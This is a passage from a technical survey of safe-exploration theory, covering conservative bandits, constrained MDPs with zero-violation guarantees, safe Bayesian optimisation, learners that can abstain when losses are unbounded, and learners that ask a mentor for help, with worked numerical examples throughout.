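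The learner can try each further arm after a shorter wait. Suppose there are four untried arms, the lowest possible mean is −1,000, and the first arm gives a reward of 0.6. Wu and colleagues assume the learner knows a limit on the noise. With their simplest confidence interval and a 5% chance of failure, the arm's mean is then at least −2.4. The learner had set aside enough for a mean of −1,000, so nearly all of its budget is available for the next arm.

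Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of Conservative UCB over n rounds with K arms besides the baseline is

√(nK) + K/(αμ₀).

The second term is the regret added by the constraint. In the example with four arms, it is 80 after a million rounds, compared with 2,000 for the first term. A simpler method, which plays only the baseline until it has built up enough reward to satisfy the constraint for the rest of the run, has a bound of √(nK)/(αμ₀), or 40,000. Wu and colleagues prove that the added regret is unavoidable, up to constant and logarithmic factors, even if the constraint has to hold only at the end. Not knowing μ₀ increases their regret bound only by a constant factor. If an adversary chooses the rewards, the second term in their bound becomes K/(αμ₀)², or 1,600 in this example, and they don't establish whether it has to be that large.

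They also ran simulations with a baseline mean of 0.5, one better arm and three worse ones. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. Lattimore's Unbalanced MOSS algorithm had low regret but broke the constraint in early rounds. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) proposes simple changes to the budget calculation and the choice of arm that may improve performance significantly.

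The budget rule doesn't carry over directly to MDPs. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the baseline policy may not rebuild the budget immediately. A bandit's baseline arm has the same mean reward in every round, but exploration in an MDP may lead the learner to a state where even the baseline policy earns little for a while.

### Staying within the limit in every episode

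Episodes of H steps avoid that problem. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies such episodes with unknown transitions, rewards and costs, where the mean reward and mean cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. The learner knows a policy π⁰ whose expected total cost c⁰ is strictly below τ. The difference τ − c⁰ is the policy's Slater gap.

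At the start of each episode, their algorithm OptPess-LP raises all its reward and cost estimates by margins that shrink as data accumulate. It follows π⁰ while the raised cost estimate of π⁰ is at or above the midpoint between c⁰ and τ. After that, it follows the policy with the highest raised reward estimate among those whose raised cost estimate is at most τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, no episode's policy has an expected cost above τ.

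A known limit on costs and a Slater gap make this exploration possible. For example, with H = 10, τ = 2 and c⁰ = 1, suppose the learner has established that π⁰ costs at most 1.5. A policy it knows nothing about can cost at most 10, because each step costs at most 1. The learner can therefore follow the unknown policy with probability 1/17 and π⁰ otherwise, which keeps the expected cost at or below 2. If each step could cost up to 100, the unknown policy could cost 1,000, and the probability could be at most about 1 in 2,000. OptPess-LP uses wider margins than this calculation, so it explores more cautiously.

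Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that zero-violation results usually assume a bounded violation at each step and a known amount of slack. Without a limit on losses, a learner needs some other protection, such as the option to abstain or a mentor to ask.

The regret of OptPess-LP over K episodes is on the order of

(H³/(τ − c⁰)) · √(S³AK),

plus a term that doesn't grow with K, and up to logarithmic factors. The best policy often uses the whole cost allowance, so the pessimistic cost estimates exclude it at first. Liu and colleagues compensate by making the algorithm more optimistic about rewards when the gap is small. For ten states, ten steps and a gap of 1, they multiply the basic confidence margin for rewards by about 4,100. For a gap of 0.1 the multiplier is about 40,500.

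A small gap also lengthens the initial phase in which the learner follows only π⁰. With two actions and the same numbers of states and steps, the bound on this phase is on the order of 2 × 10⁷ episodes for a gap of 1 and 2 × 10⁹ for a gap of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. In 2022, Bura and colleagues reduced S³ to S² in the regret bound, but the gap remains in the denominator.

A second algorithm by Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual, covers the case where the learner knows that some policy has an expected cost of c⁰, but not which one. The algorithm can't avoid violations at first, so it aims for a limit below τ and relaxes it over time, which lets later episodes make up for earlier excesses. The total violation has a bound that doesn't depend on K. In the example with a gap of 1, this bound is on the order of 2 × 10⁸, while one episode can exceed the limit by at most 8. The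 bound would therefore allow the worst possible violation in more than 20 million episodes.

The total also allows episodes below the limit to offset episodes above it. A robot that exceeds its limit by 1 in half its episodes and stays 1 below it in the rest has a total violation of zero. In 2020, Efroni and colleagues introduced a stricter measure that adds up only the excesses.

### Why strict safety needs more samples

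A learner that trains in a simulator can break the constraint there without harm, so only the policy it returns has to be safe. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, bounded the number of samples needed to learn a policy in discounted problems under two requirements. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's reward must be within ε of the best safe policy's, and its cost may exceed the limit by up to ε. Strict feasibility keeps the same reward requirement but does not let the policy exceed the cost limit at all.

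Relaxed feasibility takes no more samples than an MDP without constraints, up to logarithmic factors. Strict feasibility takes more by a factor of

(V_max/ζ)²,

where ζ is the Slater gap of the safest policy. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, this factor is 100 for a gap of 10 and 10,000 for a gap of 1.

The gap ζ affects the number of samples needed because the learner has to give up reward for a safety margin. Its cost estimates may be off by Δ, so it has to aim for an expected cost of τ − Δ. If the best policy uses the whole allowance, the learner can lower its expected cost by Δ by following the safest policy a fraction Δ/ζ of the time. This loses up to V_max · Δ/ζ in reward. To keep the loss below ε, the learner must estimate costs to within about εζ/V_max, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of that accuracy. With V_max = 100 and ε = 1, the required accuracy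 is 0.1 for a gap of 10 and 0.01 for a gap of 1.

Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the factor on every problem. The learner doesn't need to know ζ in advance, since it can estimate ζ to within a factor of 2 from a limited number of extra samples.

These results assume costs between 0 and 1. If costs are known only to be at most 10, dividing them by 10 to fit this range also divides the gap by 10. The sample bound for strict feasibility then becomes 100 times larger, even if no cost ever exceeds 1.

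Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, proved corresponding bounds for a learner that has no simulator and must collect its data in episodes. They adapted the rare, doubling-based model updates of Monotonic Value Propagation to constrained problems.

| Setting | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, discounted (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples |
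| Episodes of H steps (Liu, Li and Yang) | SAH³/ε² episodes | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes |

With ten states, two actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and a gap of 1, the formulas in the second row give 2 million and 200 million episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also has a factor of 1/(ε²ζ²) in its bound for strict feasibility without discounting.

The zero-violation guarantee of Liu, Li and Yang is weaker than that of OptPess-LP. Their algorithm underestimates costs during training in order to explore, so it may exceed the limit while it learns. After training, it returns a mixture of all the policies it has used, and the user picks one at random for each episode. The expected cost of the mixture is at most τ, but some of its policies may have expected costs above τ. This guarantee is enough for training in a simulator, but not for a robot that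 learns among people, because it doesn't cover the training period.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Someone tuning a robot controller or a brain stimulation device may have only a few dozen trials, and each setting they try must be safe. In safe Bayesian optimisation, the learner searches for the maximum of an unknown function f but may never try a setting where f is below a threshold h.

The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, starts from settings known to be safe. It fits a Gaussian process to the data, which gives each setting x a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) that grows with the distance from tested settings. The learner assumes f(x) lies within βσ(x) of μ(x). It uses the lower ends of these intervals to decide which other settings are safe. It then tries the most uncertain of the safe settings that might be the best or might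 help enlarge the safe region.

Safety therefore depends on β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review the known formulas for a valid β, which have the form

β = B + a term for noise,

where B is an upper limit on the norm of f. Informally, the norm measures how large and how irregular a function is. The Gaussian process treats f as a sum of smooth bumps of a standard width. A single bump of height 10 has a norm of 10, and a function that changes more sharply than the bumps can have a much larger norm at the same height. With bumps scaled in this way, a function's absolute value never exceeds its norm, so B also limits the reward, much as R_max does.

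If B is too small, the intervals are too narrow and the learner may consider an unsafe setting safe, while too large a B may keep it from leaving its starting point. Suppose a version of SafeOpt accepts a setting when the lower end of that setting's interval is at least h, with h = 0. It starts from a single safe setting with a true value of 5, whose nearest neighbour on the search grid has a correlation of 0.95 with it. As the learner repeatedly measures the safe setting, its prediction for the neighbour approaches 4.75, but the standard deviation of that prediction can't fall below 0.31. With β = 10, the lower end of the neighbour's interval is about 1.6 and the learner can move there, but with B = 16 or more, the lower end stays below zero and the learner never moves.

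*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applies this approach to robotics, assumes a norm limit B in its safety theorem. But as far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb, such as setting it to 2, 3 or 4. They tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, generating 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements for each function. On average, the function left the intervals somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. This number varied greatly between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

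They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one such function, again with β = 2, and it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. The experiment used only one function, and its β came from a rule of thumb rather than from a norm limit that was too low. But a valid β for a function with a norm of 10 would have been above 10, so the intervals were less than a fifth as wide as the theory requires. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that invalid norm limits also led to significant safety violations in experiments.

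### Replacing the norm limit

Fiedler and colleagues' first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, calculates β from a recent version of the formula. This restores the guarantee only if someone can supply a valid B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* argues that engineers currently cannot derive one from what they typically know about a system.

Their second remedy, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), bases safety on a limit L on how steeply f can change and a limit on the measurement noise, instead of on B. Suppose h = 0, L = 2 and the noise is at most 0.5. If the learner measures a value of 5, the true value is at least 4.5, so every setting within a distance of 2.25 is safe. In Fiedler and colleagues' experiments, LoSBO was safe and outperformed the state of the art on several classes of functions. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, handles problems with more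 dimensions, where searching a grid becomes impractical.

A limit on steepness is easier to interpret than a norm, but the user still has to know it. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L from data in this setting because the measurements needed would already have to be safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that both of LoSBO's limits are also unknown in practice, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm.

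That paper instead estimates the norm from data. It must deliberately overestimate because the obvious estimate, the norm of the fitted function, is typically lower than the norm of the true one. An earlier algorithm, *PACSBO* (2024), also works without a norm limit supplied in advance. According to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, earlier work gave only statistical guarantees for the estimated norm, whereas the 2025 paper proves that the resulting algorithm is safe.

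Such a proof has to rely on some other assumption about f. Data alone can't rule out a narrow dip between two tested settings, which can make the norm arbitrarily large without changing any measurement. An arm that has given only zeros poses the same difficulty, except that here the learner may discover its mistake by trying an unsafe setting.

### Loose bounds and invalid bounds

A bound that is too loose has very different consequences from one that is wrong, even when both are off by the same amount. In the earlier conservative bandit example, with a baseline mean of 0.5 and α = 0.1, one learner might allow for means as low as −10 while another assumes they can't be below 0.

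If the untried arm's mean is 0.6, the first learner's caution is unnecessary. It plays the baseline for 200 more rounds than the second learner before trying the arm, and gives up 0.1 per round, or 20 in total. If the arm's mean is −10, the second learner tries it after nine rounds and falls 10 below the required total. At 0.05 per round, it needs 200 baseline rounds to recover. The first learner plays those 200 rounds before trying the arm, so it never falls below the required total.

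In the constrained MDP with a limit of 2, suppose costs never exceed 1 per step. A learner that assumes a maximum of 100 can try an unknown policy only about once in 2,000 episodes instead of once in 17, which slows learning by a factor of more than 100. If costs can reach 100 per step but the learner assumes a maximum of 1, following the unknown policy once in 17 episodes can raise its expected cost to about 60.

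A loose bound is also noticeable because it slows progress, and someone who learns more about the system can tighten it later. An invalid bound may go unnoticed until the learner breaks the constraint. Until then, the learner appears to do better than one with a loose bound because it explores sooner.

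## 2020–2026: Rewards bounded above with no limit on losses

Conservative UCB and OptPess-LP can explore only because the learner knows in advance how much it can lose in a single try. Liaw and Plaut study a problem where rewards never exceed 1 but losses can be arbitrarily large. They prove that a learner can still explore with sublinear regret if it can choose not to act, if rewards change only gradually between similar situations, and if acting is beneficial in at least one known situation.

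### When a learner can make up for an error

Bounded rewards make every error recoverable in a bandit. In an MDP, they do so only if the learner starts again after each episode or can always get back to a good state. The loss from a single error then doesn't grow with the length of the run, so the learner can risk trying every action.

Without a lower limit on rewards, a single loss can be too large to make up. An error can also be irreparable if it leads to a trap, a group of states with poor rewards that the learner can't leave. With rewards between 0 and 1, a learner in a trap loses at most 1 per step, but the losses continue for the rest of the run.

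Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that most reinforcement learning guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Some papers avoid both assumptions by using discounted regret or a similar measure, which stops growing once a trapped learner does the best it can within the trap.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show that traps make learning impossible without further assumptions. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can only guess which is which, as in Brafman and Tennenholtz's example of a state with one good action. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, a wrong guess loses nearly T in reward over T steps.

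Liaw and Plaut describe a version without traps, in which one action has reward M and the other −M, with no limit on the size of M. For at least one of the two ways to assign these rewards to the actions, the learner's first choice is wrong with probability at least 1/2. A wrong choice earns 2M less than the right one, so the expected regret is at least M. The learner discovers its mistake immediately, but M can exceed any proposed regret bound.

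Limiting the gain and adding a safe action doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that in each of T rounds the learner can abstain for a reward of 0 or try an action that always gives the same reward, either 1 or −M. Abstaining reveals nothing, so the probability q that the learner ever tries the action is the same in both cases. If the reward is −M, the expected regret is at least qM, which grows without limit as M increases unless q is 0. But if q is 0 and the reward is 1, the learner always abstains and its regret is T. To do better, it needs some information about how large a loss could be before it incurs one.

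### Commit or abstain

In Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner already has a policy that works well in familiar situations and may behave unpredictably elsewhere. In each round, the learner observes an input x, a point in n-dimensional space, and either commits, which means following the policy, or abstains for a reward of 0. The inputs come independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. The origin represents a fully familiar situation, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is.

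Committing gives an average reward of r(x), plus noise. The model makes three assumptions about r.

- It never exceeds 1, but it can be arbitrarily negative.
- It is Lipschitz, which means that it differs by at most L times the distance between any two inputs.
- It is positive at the origin.

Therefore, r(x) is always above −L times the distance of x from the origin. With L = 1, committing at a distance of 5 can't lose more than 5 on average, but losses have no overall limit because inputs can be arbitrarily far away.

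Regret compares the learner with one that always makes the better choice for each input. IMED also allows unlimited losses, and its regret is only of order ln T. This is consistent with the results below because every arm in IMED's setting has a finite average loss, while the average loss from committing in the setting below can be infinite.

### How one careless commit can have infinite expected regret

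In their first theorem, Liaw and Plaut prove that if the average distance of the inputs from the origin is infinite, any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret for some reward function.

The proof uses the reward r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin. Abstaining gives 0, so committing on the first input loses at least L‖x‖ − 1 compared with the better choice. The expected loss is therefore at least L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite because the average distance is infinite.

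The Cauchy distribution has an infinite average distance. In its standard one-dimensional form, half of all inputs lie within a distance of 1, but the chance of an input beyond a large distance d is about 0.64/d. Inputs at distances between 100 and 200 add about 0.44 to the average, those between 200 and 400 add the same amount, and so does every further doubling. In most runs the first commit does little harm or even gives a positive reward, and the infinite average comes entirely from rare disasters.

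Many bandit algorithms, including UCB and IMED, start by pulling every arm once. Waiting first doesn't help, since abstaining gives the learner no information about r. Liaw and Plaut note that the proof still holds if the algorithm abstains for a fixed number of rounds before committing, or commits in the first round only with some fixed probability. To avoid infinite expected regret, the learner must account for the input's distance.

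### When every input is far away

The second theorem shows that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret when every input in a run of T rounds lies at distance T from the origin.

Consider two reward functions, r⁺(x) = 1 and r⁻(x) = 1 − L‖x‖. Both give 1 at the origin. At distance T, r⁺ still gives 1, while r⁻ gives 1 − LT. Again, let q be the probability that the learner ever commits, which is the same for both functions because it learns nothing until it does. Its expected regret is at least

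- q(LT − 1) if the reward function is r⁻, since one commit loses LT − 1,
- (1 − q)T if it is r⁺, since a learner that never commits misses a reward of 1 in every round.

With L = 1 and T = 1,000, these are 999q and 1,000(1 − q). For any q, the larger of the two is at least about 500, and in general it grows in proportion to T.

Liaw and Plaut make the same comparison in their proof, but in the last line they multiply by the smaller of q and 1 − q, which is zero for a learner that never commits. Their conclusion is still correct because the average of the two regrets is at least the smaller of (LT − 1)/2 and T/2.

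This theorem relies on inputs that move further away as T grows. With a fixed distribution, inputs as far away as T become rare in long runs, so an algorithm could abstain on far inputs and learn from near ones.

### The algorithm

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. The learner draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and covers it with cubic cells of side T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If an input falls outside these cells, the learner abstains.
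3. If an input falls in a cell, the learner takes the average reward from its earlier commits there and adds two margins. One allows for noise and shrinks as 1/√k after k commits. The other allows for differences within the cell and equals L times the cell's diagonal.
4. If the total is negative, the learner abstains. This decision is permanent, because abstaining adds no data that could change the total. Otherwise the learner commits and updates the average.

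For a million rounds in one dimension, the radius is 13.8 and the cells are 0.01 wide, which gives about 2,760 cells. This example uses L = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a standard constant, the noise margin is about 10.6/√k. If a cell's rewards average −2, the learner gives up on it after 29 commits, having lost about 58. If they average −0.1, it gives up after about 13,800 commits. With inputs spread evenly, each cell would receive only about 360, so the learner would keep committing in a cell that averages −0.1 for the whole run.

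Liaw and Plaut's algorithm, which they describe as cautious, is cautious only at its outer boundary. Inside that boundary, the learner is optimistic, as UCB is. An untried cell has an infinite noise margin, so the learner commits the first time an input falls there, even near the edge, where the reward could be about −13. SafeOpt, by contrast, tries a setting only if the lower end of that setting's confidence interval is acceptable.

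The radius also depends on the planned number of rounds, T. With L = 1, the algorithm allows possible losses of about 13.8 per commit when T is a million and 27.6 when T is a trillion, because a longer run leaves more time to make up for them. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T. If a loss stands for a patient's death, a longer run doesn't make up for it. The algorithm therefore keeps any single loss from ruining the total, but doesn't prevent harm in each round.

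### Why gains need a limit and losses need a slope

Because rewards are at most 1, a learner that abstains outside the region misses at most 1 per round. If rewards could instead grow with distance, for example as 1 + |x|, and inputs followed a Cauchy distribution, a learner that abstained on all far inputs would miss an infinite expected reward. With the same inputs, a learner that committed on the far ones would have infinite expected regret if the reward were 1 − |x|.

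The Lipschitz condition limits how much the learner can lose by committing inside the region. Since the reward is positive at the origin, a commit within 13.8 of the origin loses at most 13.8 on average when L = 1. Even if the learner lost that much once in each of the 2,760 cells, the total would be about 38,000, or less than 0.04 per round over a million rounds. Without the condition, a narrow dip near the origin could be arbitrarily deep.

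The algorithm must be given L, T and the noise level. Overstating L makes this learner less cautious, whereas overstating the worst loss made Conservative UCB more cautious. The learner uses L only to decide when to give up on a cell, and a larger value makes it slower to do so. If it assumes L = 100 in the example, the margin for differences within a cell becomes 1, and it will almost never give up on a cell whose rewards average more than −1. The radius doesn't depend on L, so if the true L is 1,000, a commit near the edge can lose 13,800 whatever value the learner uses.

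If the noise is instead understated, the margins become too narrow, and the learner may permanently abandon a good cell after a few unlucky rewards. An unknown T is easier to handle because the learner can restart with a guess twice as large whenever a run outlasts the previous guess. Liaw and Plaut leave for future work an algorithm that adapts to unknown L and noise.

### How strong the regret bound is

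The expected regret is at most on the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise and the last factor is the probability that an input lies at least ln T from the origin. The first term covers mistakes inside the region, and the second covers the rewards that the learner misses by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution, the probability of a far input goes to zero as T grows, so both terms are sublinear.

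A learner that always abstains has regret of at most T, so the bound is informative only when it is below T. In one dimension, with all constants set to 1 and the second term ignored, the bound is T^(2/3)(ln T)². This is 1.9 million at a million rounds and falls below T only after about 24 million rounds. If L and σ are both 1, L + σ² is 2, and the number of rounds needed rises to about 500 million. In two dimensions, again with constants of 1, the number of rounds needed is about 10²⁰.

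The second term soon becomes negligible for normally distributed inputs, but for Cauchy inputs it shrinks very slowly as T grows. The share of Cauchy inputs outside the region is 4.6% for a run of a million rounds and still 2.3% for a run of a trillion.

Someone who knows how common far inputs are can choose a better radius. For a trillion rounds, a radius of T^0.2 is about 250, compared with 28 for ln T, and only 0.25% of Cauchy inputs fall outside it. The second term is then of order T^0.8, but the first rises to about T^0.87, ignoring logarithms. A single commit can also lose about 250 when L = 1.

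### Simulations

The algorithm does better in simulations than the bound suggests. Liaw and Plaut tested it on one-dimensional inputs in runs of up to 500,000 rounds, with ten random seeds each. The inputs came from either a normal distribution with variance 5 or a Cauchy distribution, and the reward for committing was either always 1 or 1 − |x|. They compared the algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard algorithm that divides the inputs into cells but ignores how far away they are.

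When the reward was always 1, both learning algorithms did well and always abstaining did worst. With Cauchy inputs, the cautious learner still misses a total reward of about 24,000 at 500,000 rounds, because about 4.8% of the inputs lie outside the region.

With a reward of 1 − |x|, the learner should commit only when x is within 1 of zero. Lipschitz UCB1 performed well on normal inputs, where committing on a random input loses only about 0.8 on average. On Cauchy inputs its losses were enormous, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. Always abstaining avoided large losses but missed about 0.28 in reward per round, or 140,000 over the longest runs.

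The simulations therefore show a clear advantage in only one of the four cases, the one the algorithm was designed for. Liaw and Plaut present them as an aid to intuition, not as a rigorous test. They didn't include a rival algorithm that takes risk into account because they found none that would allow a fair comparison.

### Pessimism with a mentor

A learner that can ask for help can learn about disasters without causing them. In the work on mentors, rewards are bounded, and the danger comes from traps or other irreversible events.

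Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised learner that considers a countable set of possible worlds, one of which is real. It assigns each world a probability and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. At every step it takes the most probable worlds until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, for example 95%. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these worlds.

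Such a learner would rarely try anything new by itself, so it also estimates how well its mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if this estimate is sufficiently higher than its own worst-case value, or if its worst-case value is zero. In the long run, the learner's policy is at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability that it lets the mentor act goes to zero.

Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result about events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, for example an explosion. Among the possible worlds is one that is identical to the real world until E happens and gives a reward of zero forever afterwards. As long as E hasn't happened, this world predicts everything as well as the true one, so the learner has no reason to discard it. While the learner still considers it, the worst-case value of causing E is zero, and the learner chooses something else or asks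 the mentor. The probability that the learner is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the probability that the learner initially gave to this imagined world. The designers don't have to be able to describe E. But if w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 5% requires a β of at least 0.99999995.

The argument depends on a known lower limit for rewards, because getting zero reward forever must be the worst possible outcome. The learner can be computed in practice only for very simple sets of worlds, and it is not known how quickly its performance approaches the mentor's or how quickly its requests decline.

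Kosoy proves a regret bound for a finite set of possible MDPs, each with finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues explain that Kosoy's adviser must always act safely but needs only some chance of taking the best action. The learner can therefore outperform its adviser. The learner's average regret compared with the best policy goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. If the adviser is worse than the best policy by a fixed amount, the learner can't keep asking it on a fixed share of steps, because its average regret would stay above zero.

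### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses similarity between inputs instead of Bayesian reasoning. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. It never observes payoffs and learns only from the mentor's actions. The main assumption is that copying what the mentor did for a similar input is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now, because the risk differs by at most L times the distance between the inputs.

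This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the range is divided into 30,000 sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section. The other action's risk of catastrophe is zero at the edges of the section and 1 in 60,000 in the middle, which satisfies the assumption for L = 1. A learner that asks the mentor only 1,000 times has no information about at least 29,000 sections and chooses the wrong action there about half the time. Over a million rounds, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%, while the mentor's is 100%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that this gap approaches 100% in the worst case for any algorithm whose number of requests grows more slowly than T.

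If the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the total added risk over the run can be made to go to zero as T grows. The learner predicts what the mentor would do. If the mentor has taken the predicted action for a sufficiently similar input, the learner takes it too. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The learner makes few mistakes because the class is learnable, and each mistake adds little risk because the mentor has taken the same action for a similar input.

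Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether a learner could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut and colleagues answered this a year later for MDPs with infinitely many states, under similar assumptions. Suppose L = 1 and the learner follows its own prediction only if the mentor has taken the same action in a state within a distance of 0.001 of the current one. Each mistake then changes the probabilities of the next state by at most 0.001, so the chance that 30 mistakes put the learner on a different path from the mentor's is at most 3%. The learner can lose at most 1 per step on a worse path, so its expected loss from leaving the mentor's path is at most about 30,000 over a million steps.

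In n dimensions, the regret and the number of requests both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. By this estimate, a run of a million steps requires about 32,000 requests in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. The learner must also measure the distance between situations exactly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

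| Work | Rewards | Requests for help | Guarantee | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Between 0 and 1 | Probability per step goes to 0 | At least the mentor's value in the limit, and a small chance of causing a new kind of event | No rates, and not computable in practice |
| Kosoy | Bounded, since the set of MDPs is finite | Limited through the regret if the adviser is suboptimal | Average regret against the best policy goes to 0 | Finitely many MDPs and states |
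| Plaut, Zhu and Russell | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, between 0 and 1 | About T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | Total added risk goes to 0 | Covers safety but not other rewards |
| Plaut and colleagues | Between 0 and 1 | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Sublinear regret against the mentor | Almost linear in many dimensions |

None of these guarantees covers unlimited losses. In the last example, a 3% chance of a worse path is acceptable because that path loses at most 1 per step. If it could lose 1,000 per step, the same 3% would allow an expected loss of 30 million. With no limit on losses, the calculation would give no bound. Liaw and Plaut allow unlimited losses, but the inputs in their model don't depend on the learner's earlier actions, so the model has no traps.
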